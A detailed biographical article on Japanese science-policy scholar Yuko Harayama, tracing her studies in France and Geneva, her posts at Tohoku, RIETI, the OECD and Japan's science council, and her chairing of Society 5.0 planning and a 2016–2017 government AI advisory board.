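# Yuko Harayama: a career in science policy and international AI governance

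## Who is Yuko Harayama, and how did she come to study universities and innovation?

Yuko Harayama (born 1951) is a Japanese scholar of innovation and higher education who moved from research into government science policy and later into international work on artificial intelligence. She is Secretary General of the Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community, an office that supports experts working with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which links governments and specialists. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) houses the centre. She has led it since it opened in July 2024, according to NICT's *Dr. HARAYAMA Yuko Receives MIC Minister’s Award* (2025), and still held the post in June 2026, when she reported on its work in Paris (NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2026).

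| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1997 | Teaching assistant, political economy | University of Geneva, a Swiss public university |
| 1996–1997 | Visiting scholar | Stanford University, a private research university in Silicon Valley |
| 1998–2001 | Assistant professor, political economy | University of Geneva |
| 2001–2002 | Fellow | Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a Tokyo institute under Japan's economy ministry |
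| 2002 to about 2012 | Professor, Graduate School of Engineering (emeritus since 2013) | Tohoku University, a national university in Sendai |
| 2006–2007 | Part-time member | Council for Science and Technology Policy (CSTP), the Cabinet Office's science council |
| 2010–2012 | Deputy Director, Directorate for Science, Technology and Industry | OECD, a Paris body in which mostly rich countries compare policy |
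| 2013–2018 | Full-time executive member | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the later name of CSTP |
| 2020–2022 | Executive Director | RIKEN, Japan's large government-backed research institute |
| Since July 2024 | Secretary General | Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community |

Most of the starting dates come from the official CV in NICT's *Overview of GPAI*. Several end dates are better documented in NISO's speaker biography, *Dr. Yuko Harayama*, and in the University of Neuchâtel's *Laudatio de Mme Yuko Harayama* (2014), the speech given when the Swiss university awarded her an honorary doctorate. She also sat on the board of Saint-Gobain, the French building-materials group, from 2007 to 2010, and has been on the board of Toray Industries, a Japanese maker of fibres and chemicals, since 2023. Hiroshima University's *HARAYAMA Yuko* also lists a trusteeship at Yamaguchi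 University.

RIKEN's *Lab management and a career straddling the field and national borders*, an oral history interview of 25 July 2023, is essentially the only source that explains why Harayama made her career choices. She was recalling events from 25 or more years earlier, and the interviewers were two RIKEN colleagues asking friendly questions for a series on women who lead research. Other records confirm most of the milestones, but we have only her word for her motives and the conversations she reports.

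### Mathematics, education, economics

Harayama's first degree was in mathematics, from the University of Besançon in eastern France, in 1973. She had applied to Paris, but the French system sent her to Besançon, where she finished in three years and, by her account, did little except mathematics. She liked proof, but calculation bored her and she was bad at it. The CVs in *Dr. Yuko Harayama*, from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), and from the Science Council of Japan leave out this degree and list only her two doctorates from Geneva.

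She planned to go on to a master's degree and had won an exchange scholarship, but then she married and went back to Japan. At Waseda University in Tokyo she took a sort of research-student place to prepare for a master's programme, but gave it up when she was expecting her first child. For about a decade she put raising her children first and did some part-time university teaching. According to the University of Neuchâtel's speech, she started a family in the Geneva region straight after Besançon, but her own account is much more specific and probably right.

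The family moved to Geneva when her husband took a faculty post there, and she decided to become a student again. She first considered mathematics, but after sitting in on lectures she concluded that she could not make up a ten-year gap. She enrolled instead in educational sciences, where she could study at her own pace and her experience of raising children might be useful. She earned this second bachelor's degree in 1988.

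Harayama turned to economics because she could not work out what education is worth using the tools of education research. She felt less equipped as she narrowed the question to higher education and to value in the economist's sense. Her doctoral adviser told her that she would need a proper grounding in economics, so she became a first-year undergraduate for the third time. The career table printed with the RIKEN interview omits the economics degree, although she talks about it in the interview. RIETI's *HARAYAMA Yuko*, a staff page last updated in March 2004, dates it to 1992.

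She then worked on two doctorates at once, which Geneva's rules at the time made possible. A candidate found an adviser, wrote a full research proposal and defended it before a committee of professors, then had few requirements to meet until submitting the finished thesis. She says most people who enrolled never finished. She was employed in the economics faculty, so she wrote the economics thesis on weekdays and the education thesis at weekends. She received the doctorate in education in 1996 and the one in economics in 1997.

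### The question behind the two theses

In education, Harayama wanted to know how Japan could improve its universities, and she did field research on what worked in other higher education systems. In economics, she entered a debate about growth. Governments fund research and universities on much the same theory as bridges and schools, which is that public investment raises the output of the whole economy. She wanted to know why the government in particular had to invest in research, and how that investment was supposed to produce growth.

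The usual answer at the time was what economists call the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to a product on sale. A government can fund basic research and wait if this model holds, but otherwise much depends on the institutions in between. Universities are the most obvious of these, and their role in innovation connects her two fields.

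The University of Geneva's list of theses in psychology and education includes her first thesis under her double surname, Harayama-Kadokura: *Le système universitaire au Japon : l'apport de la recherche à l'enseignement universitaire* ("The university system in Japan: what research contributes to university teaching"). Edo Poglia supervised the 294-page thesis, whose subtitle indicates its subject, whether professors' research benefits the students they teach. At about the same time, she published two articles in a French-language education journal, one on teaching in Japanese universities (1996) and the other on the university's place in Japan's research system (1997).

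The economics thesis is harder to identify. *Harayama, Yuko*, an entry in VIAF, an international file that combines library catalogues, lists *Le changement technologique et le rôle de l'Etat dans la recherche-développement* ("Technological change and the role of the state in research and development"). The entry doesn't label it a thesis, but it is very likely the 1997 thesis, because the title is almost word for word the problem she describes having worked on and no other work listed there fits as well.

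### A year at Stanford

When Harayama had finished her education thesis but was still working on her economics one, her economics adviser told her that he had a year of research money and that she could spend it anywhere. She had never been to the United States. Another professor recommended Stanford, and she picked Masahiko Aoki, a Japanese scholar of economic institutions, from the list of its economists. Aoki agreed to host her, though her status took some sorting out because she had one doctorate but not yet the other. According to RIETI, she was at Stanford's Center for Economic Policy Research in 1996–1997.

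She had read about the ties between Stanford and the companies around it, but seeing them was different. Students and researchers were starting firms, and people and ideas moved both ways between the university and industry. This went well beyond the older pattern of a university doing some work for a company. She reasoned that nobody could have produced this overnight, so she looked into its history. She spent much of the year on Stanford's archives and interviewed several of the people who had brought about the change and were still alive.

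Harayama's 2001 chapter in a Japanese book on university reform, which Aoki co-edited, gives the clearest idea of what she did with the material. The chapter, listed in RIETI's *原山 優子* (the Japanese version of her staff page), deals with the industrial development of Silicon Valley and the changes in Stanford's curriculum. The curriculum is an interesting choice of evidence because accounts of the Valley tend to be about founders and investors, whereas a university controls its curriculum and another university could copy it.

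The Stanford work was more or less meant to encourage copying. Harayama calls it "action research", in which the scholar tries to change the thing under study, and says she already wanted to prompt change in the real world. But in 1997 she had no Japanese university to change. The closest equivalent in her Geneva years was the city's Japanese supplementary school, on a much smaller scale. She chaired its management board that year, and VIAF lists a study under her name evaluating the school and its future.

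Aoki passed a paper Harayama had written on Stanford to his colleague Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian known for his work on how technologies develop. Rosenberg wanted to meet her, but she had already gone back to Geneva, so they met in London. As she recalls, he told her that few people had studied how higher education affects innovation, that the work was valuable, and that trying to publish it in a prestigious journal might be a poor use of her time. Few journals had shown interest in his own paper on the mechanism of innovation, and he had written a monograph instead. He suggested she do the same.

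She says that she took the advice but does not name the book. The most likely candidate is *Le système universitaire japonais*, which Economica published in Paris in 2000 according to her CVs, or in July 2001 according to RIETI's catalogue. The timing fits, as does her description of her research before she returned to Japan, in which she used real Japanese universities as case studies to build a model of the national system. However, the title is nearly the same as that of her education thesis, which she had finished before she met Rosenberg, so the book may draw more on the thesis than on the Stanford paper he admired. A later Japanese book, *Sangaku renkei* ("University–industry collaboration", 2003), is closer to that paper in subject, and its subtitle describes a design for institutions that would raise the power to innovate, but the French book still seems the better guess.

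### Geneva and the move to RIETI

Harayama was a teaching assistant in Geneva from 1992 to 1997 and became an assistant professor in 1998, according to her CVs. In the RIKEN interview, she says she was an assistant professor in the economics faculty while still writing her theses, which would mean before 1997, but later calls the job a teaching assistantship. The confusion probably comes from translation, because RIETI's Japanese page uses two similar words for the two ranks. The University of Neuchâtel gives the second post its Swiss title, *maître-assistante*, a junior teaching rank usually held after the doctorate.

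Her publications from Geneva cover a wide range of subjects. She co-wrote a 1997 textbook on environmental taxes, wrote a 1998 working paper on the Japanese economy's problems, and helped to evaluate how Switzerland governs its universities. She also worked with a Neuchâtel professor named Zarin on two studies of Swiss innovation, one of them on how knowledge develops in the French-speaking cantons. *Technological Paradigm Change and the Role of University Research* (2000) is the paper closest to her main question. It uses the case of micromachines, which are very small mechanical devices, to examine what Japanese research universities contribute when a technology changes direction.

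Then Aoki became president of RIETI, which the government had just turned into an independent agency under the economy ministry, and invited her to join. Harayama says the invitation surprised her. She had assumed Japanese employers would not readily accept her and had never seriously thought of working in Japan. Colleagues in Geneva predicted she would find Japan stifling for women and be back within a few years, and she told them they were probably right.

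The offer was less sudden than it sounds, because Aoki's institute already knew her work. She had been a visiting researcher at the ministry's research institute from June to September 1999. In February 2001, still listing Geneva as her affiliation, she wrote a discussion paper for RIETI's series, *欧米大学システムの形成と変革* (2001) ("The formation and transformation of Western university systems"). Japanese universities were then facing a shrinking population of 18-year-olds, a plan to turn the national universities into independent corporations, and pressure to compete and to work with industry. She asked whether any of this was unique to Japan, what part governments played in Europe and America, and whether Japan could borrow any of their responses. She ranked American universities first at adapting to change.

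Her main work in that first year at RIETI was *Japanese Technology Policy* (2001), a history based on published sources and interviews with officials. In it, she challenges the stereotype of a Japanese state that picks technologies and works closely with industry. She points out that industry performs more than 70% of the country's research and development. Rosenberg's influence appears on the first page, in the idea that science and technology are path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices limit later ones.

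The best part is her account of the "Big Projects", a scheme the trade ministry began in 1966 for research too risky and expensive for companies to start alone. The ministry consulted industry and chose an area of technology. Its science agency then designed a project, and the companies formed an association to coordinate the work. The government paid for all of it and owned the patents, though the participating firms had priority in using them. Each firm or laboratory worked separately on its own portion, so they cooperated mostly by meeting and exchanging information. Harayama found that officials could hardly alter a plan once they had fixed it, and that the results did not easily become products.

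By this account, the stereotype is half right. The ministry did choose, but it chose together with industry, and the choice was fairly easy through the 1960s and 1970s because Japan could follow the United States. Once Japan had caught up, in the 1980s, it had no country left to follow. Harayama also traces the scheme's reasoning to the linear model, which connects the paper to her doctoral question, since funding research had not reliably led to products.

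She soon left for Tohoku University, which had recruited her for a new department in its engineering school. She started there in April 2002 and kept a faculty fellowship at RIETI until March 2004. The CVs from JST and the Science Council of Japan put the Tohoku appointment in 2001, but 2002 is the safer date. RIETI's page gives the month as well as the year, and by her own account she was already working at RIETI when the university telephoned.

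## What did she do at Tohoku University and the OECD?

Harayama says the call from Tohoku was unexpected. The university's Graduate School of Engineering was setting up a Department of Management Science and Technology, and planned to take about half the professors from engineering and half from fields such as economics, business and policy studies. It had plenty of engineers but little idea where to find the other professors. A professor in Tohoku's economics faculty, who had organised events with Harayama, recommended her.

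Harayama had never held a proper university post in Japan. She told RIKEN that she had studied Japanese universities as a complete outsider, never having been a student or a teacher at one, though she had briefly been a research student at Waseda. She accepted Tohoku's offer because the new department was a chance to do action research and to help engineering students in Sendai start companies, as students at Stanford did.

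### Why an engineering school hired economists

The department was meant to teach engineers early, ideally as undergraduates, how a technology becomes a product that people use. Hiroyuki Abe, the university's president and an engineer, thought engineering teaching lacked something and backed the plan. Abe may also have heard of Harayama from Masahiko Aoki, her host at Stanford and her boss at RIETI. An undated Cabinet Office roster from Abe's time as president lists both men on a panel on reforming Japan's research system. But Aoki's role is only a guess, and Harayama mentions only the economics professor.

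She heard later that Tohoku had first considered two programmes, an MBA in the economics school and a programme in management of technology (MOT) in the engineering school. MOT teaches people how to develop technologies and bring them to market. The engineering school opened its programme first, and by her account the MBA never opened.

The university's current descriptions of the department emphasise engineering more than hers does. Tohoku University's *Features and Philosophy of the Department* focuses on mathematical models of energy, materials, networks and risk, and does not mention start-ups. Tohoku University's *Department of Management Science and Technology* is closer to her description, as it includes the relationship between innovation and the economy and the aim of training engineers who can run large technology projects as well as invent things. The department may have moved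 towards engineering after she left, or she may best remember her own part of it. She expects that a lot has changed.

### Agreeing on what a degree is worth

The first job was to decide what a student had to do to earn a degree. Every master's student writes a thesis, but the standards for judging one differ greatly between fields, and Harayama found that this was true even within engineering. The department could not give the same degree for work of obviously different quality, and an economist had no good way of telling whether a thesis on materials, for example, was better or worse than one on patent policy.

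The professors settled on rough equivalents. For a master's degree, they chose one engineering conference and one economics conference, and required work good enough to present at either. For a doctorate, they compared theses from both fields and aimed for work that a journal of a certain standard would accept. This was a sensible approach, but work that falls between two fields may not suit the conferences or journals of either, and the department existed to encourage such work.

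The rule for thesis committees helped with that. Besides the supervisor and an outside professor, each committee included a department member from the other field, so an engineering student also had to satisfy an economist. Harayama calls the arrangement a provisional rulebook. The first year was largely trial and error, and the standards took a few years to settle.

She ran her own laboratory much more loosely. She and an associate professor each did their own research, alongside students and a few postdoctoral researchers. Some students were engineers who cared more about how technologies spread than about inventing new ones, while others had studied business and wanted to learn some engineering. She suggested topics but expected students to choose. She was shocked when students asked her permission to talk to another professor.

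She describes herself as a "lone wolf" who wrote nearly all her papers alone. Her main book from the period is *Sangaku renkei*, which RIETI dates to April 2003. She had been at Tohoku for only a year by then, so the book probably draws more on her earlier research than on what she learned in the department.

### Was Tohoku first?

Harayama told RIKEN that Tohoku was the first Japanese university to award master's or doctoral degrees in management of technology. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

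Kenzo Fujisue's *東京大学工学部システム創成学科における MOT 教育* ("MOT education in the University of Tokyo's Department of Systems Innovation", 2000) describes a University of Tokyo course that began in April 2000, two years before Tohoku's department opened, and had technology management as one of its two main strands. The course belonged to the undergraduate engineering faculty, so it doesn't contradict a claim about graduate degrees.

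It is also hard to say what counts as an MOT degree. The name of Tohoku's department doesn't settle the question, and people used the label "MOT" freely. Kumada and Nakajima (2008), in *理工系学生に対する知財教育* ("Intellectual property education for science and engineering students"), apply it to a training programme in intellectual property that Tohoku's engineering school ran from 2003 to 2007. Another university could easily have awarded a similar degree earlier under a different name, since Tohoku's first master's students would normally not have graduated until 2004.

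Neither of Tohoku's own descriptions of the department includes the claim that it was first, which is a little surprising because universities usually advertise such things. Tohoku was clearly early, but Harayama is the only source for that claim. She also traces the university's science park and other work with industry back to the MOT programme. That seems to give one department too much credit, since a university this strong in engineering would have attracted industrial partners anyway.

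### University reform, the region and Rokkasho

In 2004, two years after Harayama arrived at Tohoku, Japan turned its national universities from parts of the government into separate legal bodies. Tohoku had to work out how to run itself as one. Harayama had studied how universities work and had experience of them abroad, so the university asked for her advice. She remembers giving opinions on its future when she still hardly knew her way around the campus.

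She counts this as experience of managing a whole university, though it seems closer to advising. Saint-Gobain's *Combined Ordinary and Extraordinary Shareholders’ Meeting* (2007), a notice to the French company's shareholders, also describes her as executive adviser to Tohoku's president since 2005. What she recommended to Tohoku is unknown. Her CV from JST adds a special professorship in 2004–2005 at the National Institution for Academic Degrees and University Evaluation.

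She started working on the region partly because she was new to it. She had never lived in Japan outside the Tokyo area, and she thought the best way to get to know Sendai was to work with people there. She organised discussions about whether the region was making good economic use of the university's discoveries and how it could do better.

The World Bank was then studying regional innovation in several countries. The Development Bank of Japan handled the Japanese study, and staff at its Tohoku branch did the regional part. Harayama worked on both. She assembled a team of students and postdoctoral researchers from her department, including a master's student who had just started. Her interviewer at RIKEN calls her a short-term consultant to the World Bank, which suggests a fairly limited role. She describes how the project helped her student and added to her own knowledge of the region,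 but not what it found.

The visits to Rokkasho were more unusual for an engineering school. Rokkasho is a village in Aomori Prefecture, at the northern end of Japan's main island, with a large complex for processing nuclear fuel. Harayama's associate professor had trained as a nuclear engineer but had moved into public dialogue about the problems of nuclear power. The two of them took students to see the site and meet residents and high school pupils, and the laboratory invited local pupils to Tohoku in return. Students from other departments could join.

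These exchanges let future engineers hear from people who live beside a nuclear facility. The visits went both ways, which made the exchanges more than a site tour. But Harayama doesn't say when the exchanges happened, how many people took part or whether anyone changed their mind. Her colleague probably deserves much of the credit, since this was his field.

### The science council and Saint-Gobain

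By the mid-2000s, the Japanese government wanted to promote innovation, and officials asked Harayama to help make the policies she had been studying. JST lists her as a Cabinet Office programme director in 2005, responsible for local science and technology clusters, which are groups of universities, laboratories and companies doing related work in one area. The job was close to what she was already doing in Sendai. It was part of a scheme to coordinate research policy by theme, whose other themes included hydrogen, biomass and infectious diseases.

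In 2006, she joined the Council for Science and Technology Policy (CSTP) as a side job, which she did for two years while working full time at Tohoku. Her title in the career table that accompanies the RIKEN interview is "executive member" both for this term and for the one that began in 2013, but the later position was full-time.

A Cabinet Office roster lists her among eight council members on its panel for reforming the science and technology system. Abe, who had backed her department when he was Tohoku's president, was also one of the eight, but there is no evidence either way on whether he had a role in her appointment. She had left the council by the time of its roster of 6 January 2009, and Gender Summit's *GS10 Speakers* says she "rejoined" in 2013. She describes her first term without identifying any decision she influenced.

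Harayama joined the board of Saint-Gobain in June 2007. Sehoon Lee, a director, did not want another term, and the board proposed her as his replacement on the advice of its appointments committee. She had no other directorships. Shareholders approved her with 99.78% of the vote, according to Saint-Gobain's *AGM 2007* (2007). This was the highest figure among the five directors on the ballot, all of whom received more than 95%.

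Saint-Gobain did not explain why it chose her, but it probably valued her expertise in innovation, her studies in France and her time on the Japanese government's science council. The board met about eight times a year, reviewed the group's strategy and had to approve any investment above €150 million. Saint-Gobain's annual report for 2010 lists her fees as €46,102 for 2009 and €29,563 for 2010. It records that she left on 1 September 2010, about nine months before her four-year term was due to end. Its account of the search for a successor gives no reason for her departure, but the most likely one is that she started work at the OECD that year.

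### Two years at the OECD

The OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Industry brings member countries together to compare their research and industry policies and discuss which ones to adopt. It cannot give governments orders, so its influence depends on the quality of its comparisons and on getting national officials to agree. As deputy director, Harayama helped the director run this work. She says that her formal duties "more or less amounted to promoting discussion", and that she also got involved in various other things.

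By her account, she applied in writing when the OECD post fell vacant, and was interviewed by remote link from the OECD's Tokyo office by about six people in Paris. When they asked about her leadership experience, she felt she didn't have much. She thought of the Japanese supplementary school in Geneva, which her children had attended on Saturdays and whose board she had chaired.

The school had around 150 pupils. It employed a principal and teachers, but the board of parents was in charge and had to raise the money itself. The board members were good at explaining why a proposal wouldn't work, and she had to bring them to agreement without being able to give orders.

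This was a good answer, because an OECD official is in much the same position with national governments. It is unclear whether it won her the job, since only Harayama has described the interview, and by then she could also list her time on the science council and her work for Tohoku's president on her application.

She had to think hard about this move, and she ranks it with her return to Japan as one of the biggest of her career. She says she becomes restless about every ten years, usually once a job is going smoothly. She also likes to have something to fall back on, which Tohoku provided by giving her two years of sabbatical leave.

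Her biographies appear to disagree about how long she spent at Tohoku, and the leave probably explains why. Science|Business' *RIKEN appoints new Executive Director* dates the OECD post to 2010–2012, which leaves only eight years at Tohoku before it. An undated biography from the World Intellectual Property Organization lists ten years at Tohoku and two at the OECD. The figures are consistent if the ten years include the two she spent in Paris.

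The same biography says that France made her a chevalier of the Légion d'honneur, the country's highest order, in 2011, but doesn't say why. Her biographies don't name any OECD report, speech or project as hers. Many staff and national delegates contribute to the directorate's publications, so her title alone is no reason to credit her with them.

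## What did she do on Japan's national science council from 2013 to 2018?

Harayama returned to the council in March 2013, according to *Society 5.0*, an interview in Hitachi Hyoron, the technology journal of the Japanese industrial group Hitachi. Unlike her first term, this one was full-time. The council was then called CSTP. It became CSTI on 19 May 2014, when an amended law took effect, according to slides by the science minister, Ichita Yamamoto (2014). Biographies that say she joined CSTI in 2013 are using the later name.

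### A council with its own money

The prime minister chairs CSTI. According to Harayama's slides for a British–Japanese meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2016), the council had seven cabinet members, including the prime minister, and eight executive members from outside the cabinet. Most of the executive members had demanding jobs elsewhere. The minutes of CSTI's first meeting (2014) list the chairman of Toyota and the president of Osaka University among them, and show only Harayama and Kazuo Kyuma as full-time.

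That meeting lasted half an hour. Ministers and members made short statements, and the council approved the year's funding for its new research programme exactly as Yamamoto had proposed. The real decisions evidently came earlier, so a full-time member probably had the most influence during the preparation.

The council gained new powers when it was renamed. The bill that renamed it also gave the Cabinet Office the job of drafting the government's five-year science plan and coordinating the ministries' science budgets. Yamamoto's slides from February 2014 include a new fund of 50 billion yen, which the council would distribute itself across ministries and fields.

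The fund paid for the Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP). Ministries had usually each funded their own research institutes, but under SIP the money stayed in the Cabinet Office and one director was in charge of each topic. The first ten topics included combustion engines, seabed resources and self-driving vehicles. Executive members and outside experts assessed each director's plan before the council approved the funding.

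In her only recorded remark at the first meeting, Harayama described SIP as something like an experiment. Each topic would try its own mix of regulatory reform, research centres and links between laboratories and companies, and successful examples could then spread. This is close to what she calls action research, carried out with a national budget.

### Chairing the Fifth Basic Plan

The Fifth Basic Plan set Japan's science priorities for 2016 to 2020. Its target for government research spending was 1% of GDP, or 26 trillion yen over the five years. A CSTI panel prepared the plan, starting with a meeting of 21 members on 4 December 2014. Harayama chaired the panel's fifteenth meeting, on 10 December 2015, which had a near-final draft on the agenda. The cabinet adopted the plan on 22 January 2016.

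It is less clear who thought of Society 5.0, the plan's name for the society Japan should aim for. The Slovenia Times' *Society 5.0*, an interview from after she left the government, calls Harayama "one of the initiators". That is fair, because she was chairing the panel while the idea took shape. In September 2015 the panel discussed future industries and the transformation of society, the theme of the plan's chapter on Society 5.0. But there is no evidence that she coined the name or wrote the chapter, and she usually says "we" when she talks about it.

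By Harayama's account, earlier planners had picked important technologies and planned five years of work on them. The panel thought digital technology was changing society too quickly for this, so it decided to start with the kind of society people wanted. Harayama told The Slovenia Times that the old approach had suited Japan when it was catching up with America and Europe. She had made much the same argument at RIETI in 2001, in her history of the trade ministry's Big Projects.

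### Society 5.0

The plan describes a "super smart society" that combines the physical world with cyberspace. It would supply goods and services to the people who need them, when they need them and in the right amount. Four kinds of society came before it, and Harayama's slides for the British–Japanese meeting draw a lesson from each:

| Society | What characterised it | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, hunting and gathering | Living in symbiosis with nature | Sustainability |
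| 2.0, farming | The beginnings of human organisation | Inclusiveness |
| 3.0, industry | Mastery of power and mass production | Efficiency |
| 4.0, information | Networks and intangible assets | The power of intellect |

The table is very rough as history. Farming is an odd source for inclusiveness, especially since another set of Harayama's slides, *「Society 5.0」にみる我が国の未来社会像* (2017) ("Japan's future society as seen in Society 5.0"), links farming to the rise of the state. The table makes more sense as a list of the values she wanted science policy to serve.

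Her main point, which she made to Hitachi Hyoron, was that technology had led social development and policy should now begin with how to build a society that makes people happy and gives them a sense of worth. She saw digital technology as only a means to that end. She gave The Slovenia Times the example of farming, where young people were leaving for the cities and the average age was very high. She said data on weather, crops and markets could make a farm a business that a young person might want to run.

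She also cited self-driving cars, which could help old people leave the house and stay active. She said the car project came from the new way of thinking, but self-driving vehicles were already among SIP's topics in May 2014, about seven months before the panel on the Basic Plan first met. Concern for old people may have been behind that choice too, but the government was already funding the technology when Society 5.0 gave it a human purpose.

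Economic growth also remained a large part of the argument. Harayama's *GDP600兆円へ 科学技術イノベーション政策が目指すはSociety 5.0!* (2016) ("Towards a GDP of 600 trillion yen: science, technology and innovation policy aims for Society 5.0!") presents Society 5.0 as a route to the government's growth target. Her slides cover Japan's labour productivity and working-age population before turning to technology. A human-centred policy can also raise GDP, but the two aims may conflict, and her slides don't discuss which should take priority.

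The most substantial criticism comes from James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), which draws on policy documents and interviews with three members of government committees. Wright argues that Society 5.0 is nearly a rebranding of the "information society" that Japanese officials and companies had promoted since the late 1960s. Both rest on the ideas that new technology will remove social divisions and that society develops in response to technology. He calls the result "ethics-washing on a national scale", because ethics has only the minor role of easing the adoption of new technology, while existing problems, such as sex discrimination, go unaddressed.

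Neither Harayama nor the government appears to have answered him. She had expressed a doubt of her own in January 2017, asking on the last of her slides about Japan's future society whether government-led innovation had limits and who its main actors should really be. Wright's charge of technological determinism doesn't fit her stated view that society should choose first, but the history of the car project more or less matches his description.

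### The AI advisory board

The Fifth Basic Plan also called for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of new technologies. The government was to bring together the people affected, predict benefits, costs and unintended uses, and then consider what rules to make. The AI advisory board, which began work in May 2016 with Harayama as chair, applied this approach to artificial intelligence.

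According to the Cabinet Office briefing *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会* (2016), which is named after the board, the board's purpose was to help AI research and use develop soundly, because AI was the key to Society 5.0. The board was to work from concrete cases, balance benefits against risks, and consider only technologies that existed or would exist soon.

The board had 12 members. Besides Harayama, they were:

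- two AI researchers and the head of Preferred Networks, a machine-learning company;
- a mathematician who was trying to build an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam;
- two economists;
- specialists in labour law and information law, and an intellectual property lawyer;
- a scholar of education and philosophy;
- Arisa Ema, who studies the relationship between science and society.

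Eight government offices sent observers. The mix resembles Harayama's department at Tohoku, where economists and engineers had to judge the same theses.

The board asked the public for views through a Cabinet Office web questionnaire from 7 to 31 July 2016 and received 110 replies. That many replies could reveal worries the experts had missed, but it is far too few to measure public opinion, and people who answer a government questionnaire on AI are hardly typical. At a workshop on 13 October, members also worked with outside experts and students on the issues common to different cases.

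Visitors to Miraikan, Tokyo's national science museum, could join short workshops two or three times a week from 26 November, according to the Cabinet Office's log of the board's activities. The board had already discussed a full draft of its common issues on 18 October, so visitors could influence the final wording but came too late to choose which issues the board examined.

### Who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes?

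The board used a grid of four areas of use and six headings. The areas were transport, manufacturing, personal services such as medicine and finance, and communication. The headings were ethics, law, economy, society, education, and research and development. Members took specific cases in each area, wrote down the questions under each heading, and then looked for questions that recurred.

The self-driving car in the grid controls its own speed and steering only on motorways and in traffic jams, and can stop safely if the driver collapses. Harayama's slides list the carmaker, the AI developer and the data supplier as parties that might be legally responsible if it crashes. The board added that responsibility should depend on how much of the driving was automated, on the scale from 0 to 4 then in use.

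The economic questions follow from the legal one. Insurers price a policy on the driver's age and experience, which makes little sense if faulty software causes most accidents. Manufacturers, meanwhile, have to plan for claims that would once have been made against drivers.

Under ethics, the board asked who should set a self-driving car's priorities in an emergency, and whether any decision more complicated than stopping should stay with a person. Extracts from its discussions include the familiar dilemma of a car that must endanger either its driver or a pedestrian. Under research, the board said engineers would have to make the car's priorities visible, protect it from hackers and design a reliable way of handing control back.

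A handover also requires education, because the driver must know when to take over and how far to trust the machine. The social questions were whether anyone could make old people use automated cars, and whether drivers who preferred to steer would come into conflict with those who did not.

The grid raised questions that a single specialist might have missed. A lawyer alone might have considered only liability, and an engineer only the handover. The October draft recommends settling liability in advance for each level of automation and insuring against the remaining risk, but it doesn't decide whether the carmaker, the developer or the data supplier is liable for the crash.

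It also supports part of Wright's criticism. The description of the car starts when the technology is already common and its benefits are already real, and other cases follow the same pattern. Members asked more about how society should cope with these products than about whether it wanted them. However, they insisted that nobody should have to use AI, which a technological determinist would not say.

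### The 2017 report

The board issued its report, *「人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会」報告書*, on 24 March 2017. Its findings are issues for others to consider, under the same six headings:

| Heading | Issues |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Changing relations between people and machines; AI that steers feelings, beliefs or behaviour without people knowing, or ranks them; ideas of human ability and emotion; the value of work made with AI |
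| Law | Liability and insurance for accidents; use of big data while protecting privacy; rights in works made with AI; possible changes to laws and basic legal concepts |
| Economy | Changes in individuals' work; changes in employment and companies; policies that help workers to change jobs |
| Education | Learning to use AI properly; developing abilities that only humans have |
| Society | Freedom in how people engage with AI; unequal access, unequal costs and discrimination; dependence and social conflict |
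| Research and development | Ethics and accountability; security, privacy, controllability and transparency; clear communication and more research with the humanities and social sciences; a variety of AI technologies |

Most of this was already in the October draft. The board gave insurance and discrimination more prominence and added the points about the humanities and the variety of AI. The list is sensible and broad, but it doesn't rank the problems, so it would give little help to an official with money for only two of them.

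### "Not science fiction"

In her slides for the British–Japanese meeting, Harayama limited the discussion to technologies that would be available in the near future, "not science fiction!" She also asked whether people could accept an AI that insidiously changes their minds, how researchers could keep AI controllable, and what to do about off switches. These questions fit that limit because she thought manipulation and loss of control were possible with ordinary products such as recommendation systems and cars.

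The limit made the work much easier because Harayama's board could discuss concrete things, such as steering wheels. Wright interviewed someone who had helped to draft AI principles for a separate group at the communications ministry. In that group, computer scientists argued that humans would not be able to control future AI, legal scholars insisted that humans must control it, and the members settled on abstract wording that everyone could accept.

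Some of its near-term questions are also still relevant. In 2016 members asked whether a chatbot that can pass for a human should always disclose that it is an AI, whether people might become dependent on one, and who owns a machine-made work in a famous artist's style. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, dates wider Japanese interest in AI risks to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

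But the limit excluded systems that become much more capable than their makers expected. The grid's entries on control cover malfunctions, runaway robots, hackers and handovers, but not an AI that resists shutdown, which is when an off switch matters most. The final report has a two-page aside on whether AI will surpass humans, and cites Beneficial AI 2017, a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. So the board knew about the subject but kept it out of the main analysis.

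Ichikawa suggests a cultural explanation for Japan's relative lack of concern about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most things a human can. Shinto and Buddhism draw a less sharp line between people and things than Christianity does, and Japanese popular culture tends to show robots as friends. This may partly explain public attitudes, but it is a very broad claim, and the board's mandate is enough to explain the board's own lack of concern.

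### The G7 and the 2019 principles

Harayama spoke about the work to representatives of 35 countries at a meeting of science ministers in October 2016, and presented it at an OECD forum on AI that November. In 2017 she was Japan's "focal point" in the G7's innovation advisory group, according to *Yuko Harayama* (2017), a page by Team Digitale, the Italian government's digital team. The term suggests that she was Japan's main contact, but what she contributed to the group is unknown.

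Japan's main statement on AI ethics, the government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, came out in March 2019, after Harayama had left CSTI. Its seven principles cover human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness and transparency, and innovation. Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired the council that wrote it. Minutes from October 2018 show that Arisa Ema was a member of both that council and Harayama's board, but there is no evidence that Harayama took part in the drafting.

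Like the board's report, the principles address manipulation, over-dependence on AI, unequal access and the need for education. But these concerns were widespread by 2019, and one member of the drafting council told Wright that the council had compared and combined existing international principles. Wright traces the text mainly to two sets of guidelines from the communications ministry. The board's work was probably one influence among several.

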